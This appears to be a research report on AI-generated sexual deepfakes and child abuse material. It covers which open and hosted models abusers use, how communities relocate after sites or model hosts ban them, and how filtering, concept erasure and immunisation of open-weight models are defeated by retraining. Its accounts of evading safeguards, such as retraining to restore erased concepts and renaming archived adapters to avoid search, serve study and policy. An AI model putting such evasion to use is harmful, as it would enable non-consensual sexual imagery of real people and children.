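Most people on the board ask for fakes rather than make them. Cui and colleagues identified 61 users who posted under a name and shared at least five fakes each. These users posted 4,981 items, or 21% of the total, and the ten most productive posted about two-thirds of those items.

About 91% of all posts were anonymous, so these figures don't show how concentrated the other 79% of the material was. A single anonymous user may have posted hundreds of fakes, and some of the 61 users may also have posted anonymously. The study shows that a small group made a large share of the material, but not that it made most of it.

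The named producers may also have increased demand. Members of this group started all five of the threads with the most requests, and requests peaked when the most prolific of them opened new threads. Some producers seemed to use free fakes to advertise paid work elsewhere. Seventeen of the 61 also gave technical advice, which could help other users become producers.

Someone refused by a hosted product could ask for the picture on this board instead, but the researchers could match only 22.6% of requests to a reply. The true rate is probably higher, because their face-matching software could miss unclear faces. People can also ask again or use a nudify service, some of which charge as little as six cents an image, according to a study that Cui and colleagues cite. Still, asking a stranger often fails, so people who want a fake don't necessarily get one just because skilled producers exist.

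### Popularity of open video models

Kamachee and colleagues compared ten families of open video models in November 2025 by counting search results on Reddit, Civitai and a site that archives Civitai's models. On Reddit, they searched three general forums about AI images and video, and three for sexual AI content. On Civitai, they also counted videos labelled with each model. The table shows the results for three of the families.

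| What they counted | Model family | Share of non-sexual results | Share of sexual results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit search results | Wan | 15.8% | 40.1% |
| | HunyuanVideo | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| | LTX-Video | 10.9% | 0.5% |
| Models on Civitai and the archive | Wan | 41.2% | 62.0% |
| | HunyuanVideo | 23.7% | 15.9% |
| | LTX-Video | 2.5% | 5.9% |
| Videos on Civitai | Wan | 90.6% | 94.1% |
| | HunyuanVideo | 3.3% | 4.9% |
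| | LTX-Video | 6.1% | 1.0% |

Wan was used to make 94.1% of the sexual videos on Civitai and 90.6% of the other videos. Its general popularity therefore explains most of its lead in sexual videos, at least on Civitai.

Popularity only partly explains which models people use for sexual content. LTX-Video accounted for 6.1% of non-sexual videos on Civitai but only 1.0% of sexual ones. Wan made up a much larger share of sexual results than of other results, both on Reddit and among downloadable models. Each measure has its own bias. A Reddit user can mention a model without having used it, and a model may have many sexual adapters either because it makes such content well or because it makes it poorly without them. Alibaba said it had filtered sexual material out of Wan's training data, which could have increased demand for adapters.

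The counts cover sexual content in general, and Kamachee and colleagues assume that a model's use for sexual content is a reasonable guide to its use for fakes of real people. That assumption is weakest for Civitai, which had banned models of real people six months before the count. In the 4chan study, where the videos showed real people, Wan's share was 66.5%, much lower than on Civitai.

Kamachee and colleagues included only open models in their main comparison, so it doesn't measure how often people used hosted products instead. They counted Grok Imagine separately, and it accounted for 12.7% of the discussions of sexual AI video in their Reddit sample. Its share of sexual discussions was 0.58 times its share of non-sexual ones, compared with 1.39 times for Wan. The paper's main table implies a ratio of 2.54 for Wan on Reddit, so the exact difference is uncertain, but Wan's ratio is well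 above Grok's on either figure.

### Child sexual abuse material

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) monitors forums where offenders discuss their tools. Its report *Harm without limits* (2026) describes open-source systems as offenders' "tool of choice" for making child sexual abuse material with AI. On one dark web forum in December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 models, some of which offenders had trained on images of known victims.

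Some of these forums warn members not to use hosted products such as Grok Imagine, and a few ban people who try. Members fear that a company could keep records and identify them. That fear can deter offenders even if a product's filters are poor.

IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports that IWF analysts identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. IWF links part of the rise to the release of several open video models, which offenders quickly adopted. Wan and its main open rivals came out between late 2024 and early 2025, which fits that explanation. But IWF warns that its counts also depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports, and it doesn't record which generator made each item.

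The number of videos rose more than the total amount of material. IWF identified 8,029 criminal AI images and videos in 2025 and about 15,000 across 2024 and 2025, which implies about 7,000 in 2024. The total therefore grew by around 15%, while the number of still images fell. The analysts' impression is that offenders moved from images to video as video tools became easier to get.

The number of still images has since increased again. IWF (2026) announced that it had found more of them in the first half of 2026 (6,310) than in all of 2025 (4,512). The figures are from Pandey (2026), *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*.

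IWF's account of dark web forums may not apply to teenagers who make fakes of their classmates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites schools' reports that pupils had used nudify apps for this. IWF also describes a crisis in South Korea in 2024, when people circulated sexual deepfakes through Telegram networks that reached more than 200 schools and universities. More than 80% of those arrested were teenagers. Arrests are an imperfect guide to who offends, because inexperienced people may be easier to catch, but probably not all of these teenagers trained their own models.

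### Political fakes

Tests and individual cases suggest that hosted products are important for political deception, but they don't establish that these products produce most of it. NewsGuard's test of Sora and the Tow Center's test of several generators measured what the products would make on request, not what propagandists published. The New Hampshire robocall used a clone of Joe Biden's voice made with ElevenLabs, a hosted product, but one case from 2024 is weak evidence about the fakes of 2025 and 2026. None of this evidence shows what share of political fakes people made with Sora or Google's Veo.

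Hosted products probably produce a larger share of political fakes than of sexual ones. They are easy to use, and in both tests their limits let through much political material. A propagandist whose request breaks no rule has little reason to install an open model.

Counting the tools named in news reports would probably exaggerate the role of hosted products, because these often mark their output as AI-generated. Suppose that 100 political fakes circulate, half from hosted products and half from open models. If investigators can identify the tool for 80% of the hosted fakes but only 10% of the open-model fakes, they will name a hosted product in 40 cases and an open model in 5. Hosted products would then appear to account for 89% of the fakes, although they made 50%.

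A better study would sample political fakes broadly, including those without a watermark, and use a detector with measured error rates to estimate which tool made each one. Researchers would also have to decide what counts as political. Ding and colleagues cite a 2024 investigation by the American Sunlight Project that found tens of thousands of fake intimate images of 26 members of the US Congress, 25 of them women. Such images are sexual abuse, but they can also discourage women from public life.

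### How successful limits could produce this pattern

The evidence suggests that the choice of tool depends more on how dedicated the abuser is than on whether the fake is sexual or political. Dedicated communities mostly use open models to make sexual fakes, while casual abusers use whatever is convenient, including hosted products that allow abuse. But dedicated users sometimes use hosted products too. Ding and colleagues report that people formed Telegram groups to make intimate images with Grok.

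Limits that work would reduce the share of abusive material that comes from hosted products. In a hypothetical example, people would make 600 fakes with hosted products and 400 with open models if no product had limits. If limits blocked 90% of the hosted fakes, 60 would remain. The number made with open models would be 400 plus however many of the 540 blocked fakes people made there instead.

| Displacement rate | Hosted | Open | Total | Open models' share |
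|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 400 | 460 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 60 | 670 | 730 | 92% |
| 1 | 60 | 940 | 1,000 | 94% |

The limits cut the total by more than half in the first row and not at all in the last, but open models have a similar share in both. So a researcher who knew only that open models made about 90% of the fakes could not tell whether the limits had worked, because the share would also be high if abusers had always preferred open models and hardly anyone had tried the hosted products.

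We can learn more from what happens when a limit changes. Grok's abusive images surged only weeks after Kamachee and colleagues' count. This suggests that limits are one reason hosted products usually have a small share, at least among casual abusers.

Limits can't fully explain why people choose open models, because Grok Imagine allowed sexual content in November 2025 and was still less prominent than Wan on the sexual forums that Kamachee and colleagues searched. Open models also offer privacy, free use after the initial cost, and many shared adapters. Offenders on the dark web forums that ban members for using hosted products mainly fear that the company will keep records, so loosening a filter would probably win back few of them.

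## Where misuse goes when a site or model host closes to it

Data on what people do after a generator refuses them are scarce, so the closest evidence comes from websites that closed or restricted what they host. Several times, after a forum for sexual deepfakes closed or a model host banned models of real people, researchers or journalists looked for the same activity elsewhere and usually found it. But they looked mostly where committed users gather, so they would have missed people who gave up.

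### Reddit's 2018 ban and the rise of MrDeepfakes

One of the first large deepfake communities was r/deepfakes, a Reddit forum whose members put celebrities' faces onto the bodies of pornographic performers. Journalists reported on it in 2017, and Ding and colleagues put its size at more than 90,000 subscribers. Under public pressure, Reddit banned the forum in February 2018 and tightened its rules on involuntary pornography across the site.

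MrDeepfakes opened a week later, and many of the forum's members moved there. It hosted videos and had sections for technical help. The GitHub page of DeepFaceLab, a popular face-swapping program, sent users there for support. Reddit's ban removed the community from a mainstream site, but the community then had its own specialised site for seven years.

Nobody seems to have counted how many of the 90,000 subscribers moved to MrDeepfakes. Only 1,880 people ever posted pictures or videos there, according to figures in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2025). Most forum members only read and watch, so dividing 1,880 by 90,000 wouldn't give a displacement rate. Nearly all the people who made deepfakes may have moved while most of their audience lost interest, or the audience may have moved too.

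### Two shocks in eight days

The US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April 2025, and it became law on 19 May. The Act requires platforms to remove reported images and makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act does not cover people who supply tools for making such images or teach others to use them.

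MrDeepfakes closed on 5 May, saying that a "critical service provider" had permanently ended its service. Nobody has confirmed that the provider acted because of the bill.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated the vote and the closure as a single event and measured what happened on three other sites over 48 weeks, from November 2024 to September 2025. They left two sites unnamed to avoid sending them visitors. Website A is a forum with 2.7 million registered users and a section for fakes, and Website B is a picture site where users tag their own posts. The third site is a 4chan board for sexual requests. In a random sample of 1,000 of its opening posts, 86.1% asked for a fake sexual image of someone. Most targets seemed to be private people, such as the poster's girlfriend, wife, co-worker or classmate.

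### How the synthetic control works

A simple before-and-after count would be misleading, because a whole site may be growing or shrinking. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro therefore built a synthetic control for each deepfake section. This is a weighted average of other sexual sections on the same site, which the law and the closure should have affected much less. They chose the weights so that the average followed the deepfake section as closely as possible before the shock. After the shock, it serves as an estimate of what would have happened otherwise:

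**estimated effect = actual deepfake posts − (*w*₁ × posts in section 1 + *w*₂ × posts in section 2 + …)**

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. Suppose a deepfake section and its synthetic control both had 1,000 posts a week before the shock. If the section then rises to 1,800 and the control to 1,100, the estimated effect is 700 posts a week, not the section's full increase of 800.

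To check whether chance could explain a gap, the researchers repeated the calculation for every suitable comparison section, as if the shock had hit that section instead. They then ranked the sections by how much worse the control fitted after the shock than before it. If the deepfake section ranks first out of 27, the p-value is 1/27, or 0.037.

| Site and section | What they counted | Average weekly gap | Rank | p-value |
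|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |
| Website A, fakes | Posts | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, fakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
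| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |

Some of these gaps are large. On Website A, the gap equals about half of the section's average weekly posts over the study period. The figure is about a third for the 4chan board and just over a tenth for Website B's "AI-generated" tag.

The evidence for an increase is weakest for 4chan. The test had only ten sections to rank, so the p-value could not fall below 0.1, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. 4chan was also offline from 14 to 25 April, just before the House vote, and posting did not return to its earlier trend until about 19 May.

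### Whether activity moved or grew

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mainly moved activity between platforms, and that it also grew overall. Their data support the claim that the shock did not reduce deepfake activity on these three sites, but are much weaker evidence that activity moved there, because the researchers did not follow individual users from MrDeepfakes to the other sites.

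Migration from MrDeepfakes also can't easily explain increases this large. MrDeepfakes received 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 134 a week, while Website A alone gained 737 posts a week. Over the 23 weeks after the vote, Website A's gap in newly active contributors adds up to about 2,560 people, more than had ever posted media on MrDeepfakes. (The researchers counted anyone who posted after two months without posting as newly active, so some people may appear twice.) MrDeepfakes was probably busier in its last years than its average suggests, but most of the growth must have come from somewhere else, and the results might look much the same even if every MrDeepfakes contributor had stopped posting.

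Better AI tools are a likely cause. Wan 2.1, whose model family came to dominate sexual AI video, appeared in early 2025. A synthetic control removes trends that a deepfake section shares with other sexual genres, but a better generator would increase the number of deepfakes and not the number of amateur photographs. The estimated effect of the law and the closure would then include the extra deepfakes.

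The pattern on Website B fits this explanation. Only the "AI-generated" tag increased significantly, and it covers anything made with AI tools, which may include pictures of invented people. The "Fakes" and "Celebrities" tags, which are more closely tied to real people, showed no significant change. The researchers acknowledge that users might also have started avoiding those two tags because of the law.

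On Website A, the rise began in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote. The researchers repeated the analysis with a start date of 16 March, a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act, and got similar gaps of 763 posts and 103 contributors a week. Some users may have anticipated the new laws, but a closure in May could not have caused them to move in March.

The study also ended nearly eight months before the Act's removal duty took effect in May 2026. The researchers found no sign of takedowns on any of the three sites, and Website A did not appear to honour removal requests. The results therefore describe how people responded to the prospect of enforcement. On 4chan, Medeiros and colleagues found that many users knew about the Act and dismissed it. But some long-standing members cited American law as a reason to share material in private messaging groups, where a count of public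 posts would miss it.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro compare their results with the effects of FOSTA and SESTA, bills against online sex trafficking that Congress passed in 2018. Two large sites for sex advertising closed within two weeks, but within months the number of advertisements and visits to offshore sites had risen significantly. That is stronger evidence of displacement, though the advertisers, with an income to protect, had more reason to move than people who share fakes for free. In research on other online communities, some bans reduced activity on the platform that imposed them, while others sent users to less visible places.

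### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai changed its rules in the same weeks, mainly because of pressure from payment companies. This makes it even harder to isolate the effect of the law or the closure. In April 2025 Civitai stopped creators from earning money from content that showed real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Its card payments still stopped on 23 May (404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*).

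That month Civitai banned all models designed to depict real people, citing payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the ban would "significantly hamper" the making of sexual deepfakes, at least for a time.

Under the ban, Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to data that Wagner and Cetinic gave to 404 Media. They had counted 33,804 adapters in January, and new uploads between January and May probably account for some of the difference.

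Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it deleted their models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users took advantage of this period by organising an archiving effort on the chat service Discord. By July they had put more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, about a tenth of the number Civitai deleted. This count leaves out copies on other sites and private machines. The models on Hugging Face could also meet much more than a tenth of the demand if the volunteers saved the most popular ones first.

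The volunteers gave the files generic names, so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. People had to know about a separate site that listed what each file was. This was a small obstacle for members of the Discord group, but a larger one for people who would previously have searched Civitai for a name.

### How Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions. Its rules prohibited sexual content made without explicit consent but did not explicitly prohibit models of real people, which can also have harmless uses such as satire.

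Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the models were still available more than a week after 404 Media's article. Some had names that openly described a pornographic purpose. Hugging Face's head of communications told Transformer that its team was "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines" and invited people to report it. After Transformer sent links to the models it had reviewed, Hugging Face removed some of them but did not ban the most prolific uploaders. In July 2026, AI Forensics found that the site still hosted tools that can generate sexual deepfakes, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*.

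Other users had moved to Tensor.Art, a model host more like Civitai. In July 2025 it too "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models under pressure from payment processors. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* concluded that creators were running out of easy places to host their models. As with blocking pirate sites, a second closure may achieve more than the first because fewer convenient alternatives remain.

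### Counts before and after the ban

There is no known published count of downloads of models of real people across all hosts before and after Civitai's ban. The closest measurement is in *Monet*, for which Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) collected 23,947 image models from eight hosts. All the models were advertised for purposes that at least one host prohibits or restricts, such as sexual content or copying protected characters.

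Civitai tightened its rules on 23 April 2025, and the next day users copied many of these models to an archive site that publishes no content policy. The archive accounts for 62% of entries dated that April, and 79% of its April entries arrived on 24 April. By May 2026 the archive still gave access to 997 models that Civitai had removed. Civitai itself had almost as many new models of this kind in May (446) as in April (451).

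These figures show how quickly a community can copy its files, but they are a poor test of the ban on models of real people. Only 935 of the 23,947 models depicted real people, and the copying followed the April rules, not the May ban. Wang and colleagues also updated their data as late as May 2026, so their monthly counts for Civitai may omit models that the site had already deleted.

They also found that the archive depended on relatively few people. It stored many of its files on Hugging Face, where 424 accounts had uploaded the 3,820 files the researchers traced. Hugging Face could therefore disrupt much of the archive by closing a few hundred accounts, at least until the owners opened new ones.

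Some signs suggest that the ban inconvenienced even committed users. Medeiros and colleagues analysed 282,154 posts from a long-running 4chan discussion of sexual fakes. Mentions of models, adapters and other resources rose briefly in July and August 2025, which they interpret as possible displacement from Civitai. Their data start on 9 June, after the ban, so they can't compare this rise with activity before it. But in one July post, a user complained that members now had to make new adapters privately, and that adapters for two celebrities could not be found.

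### How far this applies to product limits

Civitai's users could save their models by copying the files, which users of a hosted product can't do. If a hosted product starts refusing to make sexual images of real people, users who want them have to find another tool, such as a nudify service, and the results may be worse.

*A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examines 4,847 requests that Civitai users posted between October 2023 and January 2025, each offering a reward to whoever fulfilled it. The most active 20% of requesters posted about half of the requests, and the 323 requests for deepfakes of real people were even more concentrated among a few users. People who offer a reward for a deepfake and wait for someone to make it are unlikely to stop because one website closes.

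When a forum closes, its members can also follow their teachers and friends to the next one. Medeiros and colleagues identified 71 named 4chan users who started in another role and later posted fakes, and 40 of them had previously interacted with members who taught others how to make fakes. Someone who asked Grok for a bikini picture in a reply on X had no such group to follow. Criminologists have likewise found that opportunists are more likely to stop than committed offenders.

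The mix of users can change the overall displacement rate considerably. If committed users account for a share *c* of the misuse that a limit prevents, then

***d* = *c* × *d*(committed) + (1 − *c*) × *d*(casual)**

Suppose 90% of the misuse by committed users reappears elsewhere, but only 20% of the misuse by casual users does. These rates and the shares in the table are invented.

| Where the limit applies | Committed users' share of prevented misuse | Overall displacement rate |
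|---|---|---|
| Specialist forum | 95% | 0.87 |
| Mainstream app | 30% | 0.41 |

If each group behaved the same way on the forum and the app, closing the forum would prevent little of the misuse it blocked, while the app's limit would prevent more than half. A study of the forum alone would suggest that limits hardly work anywhere. The app's limit would prevent less if a few prolific users made most of its abusive images.

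A casual user who does reach a specialist forum may not get much from it. Medeiros and colleagues found that only 62 of 17,702 requests for a fake (0.4%) received a reply with an image or a tool. They probably missed many replies, because they never looked at the images and relied on software that labels posts by their text. Cui and colleagues matched a much larger share of requests on 4chan to a reply, 22.6%, but even there most went unanswered.

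They also observed a nudify app that had given users credits for recruiting others and dominated the promotional posts in six Reddit forums about sexual AI content. In October 2025 its operator changed the terms so that it could end reward schemes and cancel credits. After that, posts mentioning the app fell sharply, and many of the remaining posts were complaints about lost credits. Some users switched to other apps. Because the posts measure advertising, they do not show whether people made fewer fakes.

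## Whether open-weight models can carry limits

Closing a website or deleting adapters leaves the base models in circulation, and people can build new tools on them. A more direct approach is to publish models that are bad at making abusive images and hard to retrain, so that the limit stays in the file people download. Most of the methods developers and researchers have tried make misuse somewhat harder, but nobody has shown that any of them survives retraining by a determined user.

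### Filtering the training data

To filter training data, a developer uses a classifier to score every picture for the unwanted content and discards those above a chosen score. This can fail because the classifier misses some pictures, and because models can combine things they learned separately. Child-protection groups therefore recommend that developers delete known abuse material and also remove all pictures of children from any collection that includes adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow these recommendations.

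Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested concept filtering by comparing more than 20 ways of detecting children in captioned pictures. The best method detected 94% of the pictures of children. If a collection contained 100 million such pictures, that method would miss 6 million.

Creţu and colleagues then trained image models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. For legal and ethical reasons, they tested the models with a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses, and had people judge the results. Filtering made this picture harder to produce, but success was still likely within 12 attempts. After further training, which anyone can do with an open-weight model, the filtered model needed about as few attempts as an unfiltered one. Further training could even add a concept that a perfect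 filter had removed. They conclude that current filters offer "no protection to open-weight models".

Their standard is strict. They would call a model secure only if misusing it took an unreasonably long time, such as 20 years, where the time needed is

**time to adapt the model + time per attempt × number of attempts**

A company can protect a hosted product by making it take a very large number of attempts to get past its limits. An open-weight model would be protected only if adapting it to remove the limits took about as much effort as training a new model, and at present that usually takes less than an hour.

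An hour's work may still deter a casual abuser, though not the operator of a nudify service.

Filtering also makes a model less useful for ordinary purposes. Creţu and colleagues trained models without pictures of children, and these models were worse at drawing playgrounds, and at drawing young women when asked for a "woman" or a "mother". An earlier team removed all pictures of people from its training data and could not get the model to draw anyone, but few customers would want such a model.

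### What Stable Diffusion 2.0 shows

Kamachee and colleagues present Stable Diffusion 2.0 as a success for filtering. Stability AI trained it on part of LAION-5B, a large collection of web images, after removing adult content with a filter that LAION supplied. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for sexual images made with each generation of Stable Diffusion, and counted the sexual and non-sexual models that users derived from each generation. The numbers of non-sexual models below follow from the ratios they report.

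| On Civitai | Stable Diffusion 1.x | Stable Diffusion 2.x | How many times more for 1.x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search hits for sexual images | At least 179,345 | 128 | 1,401 |
| Sexual models | 37,075 | 186 | 199 |
| Other models | About 75,700 | About 930 | 81 |
| Sexual models for each other model | 0.49 | 0.20 | 2.4 |

The true number of hits for 1.x is probably much higher, because one of the three searches reached Civitai's limit on displayed results.

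Most of the difference in hits arose because people used version 2.x less for everything. If the number of non-sexual models is a fair measure of general popularity, version 1.x was about 81 times as popular. That leaves a factor of about 17 (1,401 divided by 81) that the filter, and anything else that made 2.x less suitable for sexual images, would explain. For derived models, the remaining factor is only 2.4.

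This correction may go too far. Someone who makes both sexual pictures and landscapes will probably use one model for both, so the filter may itself have driven away many people who would also have used version 2.x for non-sexual images. But users also complained that the new version was poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles, so the adult-content filter was not the only reason they disliked it. Creţu and colleagues also cite later work showing that 2.x models could still generate sexually explicit images despite the filter.

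The counts show that people rarely used the filtered model for sexual images, but they don't show whether people made fewer such images overall. Anyone who disliked version 2.0 could stay with 1.x, and many did. More than two years after version 2.0 came out, Hawkins and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 still had over 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face. Flux, a newer model that was popular at the time, had 1.1 million. Most of the downloads of 1.5 may have been for harmless purposes, but they show that the safer version 2.0 did not displace it.

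The filter may have prevented nearly all sexual use of version 2.0 while most such use continued with version 1.x. Stability AI would have had a better chance of reducing total sexual use if it had filtered the training data for version 1.0, when users had no comparable open model to go back to.

### Wan 2.1 and the other video developers

Alibaba also reported scoring all the training data for Wan 2.1 for sexual content and filtering out what was inappropriate. Its technical report gives no further details, and Alibaba did not reply when Kamachee and colleagues asked for them. Wan nevertheless became the leading model for sexual AI video.

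Alibaba may have set its filter too loosely, or users may have taught the model what the filter had removed. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing what the unmodified model could do. Users also had more reason to retrain Wan than Stable Diffusion 2.0, because those who disliked Stability AI's filtered model already had an unfiltered one of similar quality, while the open alternatives to Wan were mostly weaker. A filter is therefore more likely to drive users away from a mediocre model than from the best one available.

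Few developers of open video models say they have tried even this much. Kamachee and colleagues checked what the developers of ten popular model families had published about five kinds of precaution.

| Precaution | Families for which the developer mentions it |
|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | 4 (Wan, CogVideoX, Cosmos, Mochi 1) |
| Safeguards added after training | 1 (Cosmos) |
| Testing for sexual content | 1 (CogVideoX) |
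| Releasing in stages | 0 |
| A licence that mentions non-consensual intimate imagery | 5 |

All four descriptions of filtering are shorter than a paragraph. No developer reports testing what its model could do after retraining, which is the most important test for an open model. A licence is the most common precaution but the least useful, because the developer can't see what people do on their own machines.

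Developers may have done more than they reported, especially since Kamachee and colleagues read only documents in English. Kamachee's team wrote to all ten developers and received one reply, from the developers of CogVideoX, who said they had done some filtering and testing but didn't say how much. It is also hard to learn from experience, because researchers can't compare the misuse of well-protected and poorly protected models without knowing which are which.

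### Removing a concept after training

Filtering is expensive because the developer has to train the model on the reduced data. In concept erasure, also called unlearning, the developer instead adjusts the weights of a finished model until requests for the unwanted concept produce something else, and checks that other requests still work.

Researchers have recently made progress in erasing concepts from video models. *CleanVideo* (2026) reports a method that reduced the share of videos containing nudity to 1.7–7.5% on one set of test prompts, depending on the model, and to 3.5–7.9% on a harder set. Methods that leave the weights unchanged did much worse on the harder set, with rates of up to 58.4% for HunyuanVideo. *EraseSAE* (2026) tests the removal of celebrities' faces as well as nudity from HunyuanVideo and CogVideoX, and *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026) does the same for Wan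 2.2. A developer could therefore use erasure to limit likenesses as well as sexual content, but it would not protect private individuals, and neither does a list of blocked names.

Erasure can also damage the rest of the model. In one comparison in *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur*, an earlier method cut the average rate at which CogVideoX produced ten unwanted objects and animals from 56.2% to 7.4%, but it also lowered the model's picture-quality score from 0.55 to 0.39.

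These results describe the model as its developer would release it, but retraining can quickly undo ordinary erasure. In *GIFT*, Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) retrained a version of Stable Diffusion from which an established method had removed Van Gogh's style. The style returned within 100 training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. Explicit content also returned quickly. They found that someone willing to retrain the erased model could use it about as easily as the original.

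### Making removal resist retraining

Abdalla and colleagues then tried to make the removal last. Their method belongs to a family called model immunisation, which changes a model before release so that later attempts to teach it something harmful fail. They alternate between two kinds of training. In one, the model learns from ordinary pictures so that it remains useful. In the other, training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

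**immunisation loss = −(error on unwanted pictures) + *β* × (distance of internal signals from random noise)**

The minus sign means a larger error on the unwanted pictures counts as an improvement. The second term scrambles the model's internal representation of those pictures, and *β* sets that term's weight. Abdalla and colleagues added it because a model may fail to draw something but still keep most of the information needed to relearn how.

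They tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 40 sexual images, using half to immunise the model and half to simulate an attack. After 2,500 steps of retraining, the model produced only noise or failed pictures when asked for sexual content, but it could still learn harmless subjects. An earlier immunisation method, IMMA, also blocked the sexual content, but it left the model bad at learning anything else.

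This is the strongest result that Kamachee and colleagues cite for resistance to retraining, but the test was small. It covered one older image model and one concept at a time, and it stopped at 2,500 steps, so it doesn't show how much retraining it would take to defeat the method. Protection of artists' styles was weaker. It was complete for about 600 steps. The model then began to reproduce its training pictures, though it still couldn't apply the style to new subjects. Abdalla and colleagues say their method doesn't guarantee full immunity.

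Researchers extended this work in 2026 with CLAMP, a method designed to withstand thousands of steps of retraining. In November, *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested CLAMP and three other methods, and found weaknesses in CLAMP. Chris Thomas of Virginia Tech is an author of both that paper and the CLAMP paper.

Designers of these methods usually simulate an attacker while they immunise the model. Li and colleagues asked what happens if a real attacker does something slightly different. They measured how closely pictures from a retrained model matched a forbidden artist's style. If *U* is that similarity, then

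**protection = 100 × (*U* for the original model − *U* for the immunised model) / *U* for the original model**

A score of zero means immunisation made no difference, and a negative score means the immunised model learned the style better than the original did. The table gives averages for the three methods tested on several artists' styles.

| Method | Retraining as the designers expected | Retraining with one setting changed |
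|---|---|---|
| IMMA | 20.0 | 3.5 |
| CLAMP | 29.5 | 9.2 |
| MIMA | 20.8 | −5.3 |

The scores in the middle column are better than they may seem, because even unrelated pictures have some measurable similarity, and the sample pictures from models with such scores lacked the artist's style. But changing one setting removed most of the protection, and Li and colleagues didn't restore it by immunising models against the changed setting. The fourth method, which they tested on image recognition instead of image generation, also weakened.

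These results don't directly refute the 2,500-step finding, because Li and colleagues tested artists' styles and everyday objects, not sexual images, and did not test Abdalla and colleagues' method. That method doesn't simulate a particular attack, so it may depend less on predicting what an attacker will do. But CLAMP's designers had reported lasting protection too, and most of it disappeared when other people retrained the model in ways the designers hadn't assumed. Until someone tests Abdalla and colleagues' method in the same way, a developer would be unwise to rely on it.

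An immunised model may still stop people who follow a standard online tutorial and give up when it doesn't work. That benefit probably wouldn't last long if a more skilled user published a version with the protection removed.

### Releasing in stages

A staged release can reveal how easily users get round a model's safeguards, particularly if customers can first retrain the model on the developer's servers. The results can inform the decision to publish the weights, but staging provides no further protection once they are public.

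Staging therefore helps only if the developer allows enough time and is willing to stop. MiniMax released H3's weights three days after launching the model, which left little time to learn how people would misuse it.

### Laws on nudification tools and model makers

Britain now has criminal offences aimed at the tools. The Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April 2026, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). Section 99, *Purported intimate image generators*, makes it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing "for use as a generator" of fake intimate images. The offence took effect on 29 June, according to PHB's *UK Online Safety Rules and Age Checks* (2026). The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) introduces guidance for police, published in October.

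The law appears to cover some downloadable files. According to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*, a generator can be a program, a service or "information in electronic form", which seems to include a file of model weights. The file's purpose also matters, and is harder to establish. Kingsley Napley (2026), a law firm, says the offence targets the providers and distributors of software designed to strip clothes from images. That would probably cover an adapter made to undress women in photographs, but not a general-purpose model such as Wan, even if many people use it for that. Courts may have to decide cases in between, such as a model whose maker trained it on adult content and advertises it for making pictures of invented people.

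For generators of child sexual abuse material, the Act also makes possession an offence. The offence therefore covers copies on private machines, which developers and model hosts cannot delete. A hosting company that unknowingly stores such a generator for a user does not commit the offence if it promptly removes the file once it finds out.

British ministers can also let approved organisations possess these generators to test what models can do, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*. This could improve the evidence on safeguards, since legal risk was one reason Creţu and colleagues had to test pictures of children wearing glasses.

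Other British rules apply to services or users. Osborne Clarke says the government could extend duties under the Online Safety Act to providers of "AI services", but that may do little about a model running on someone's own computer. Since February 2026, however, it has been a crime to use any tool to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, even if nobody shares it.

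The European Union's ban on AI nudification tools took effect only this week, so no court has had time to settle how it applies to a general-purpose model that anyone can download. The EU's AI Act also requires providers of image and video generators to make their output identifiable, for example with a watermark, as Hawkins and colleagues explain, but this doesn't limit what the generators can make.

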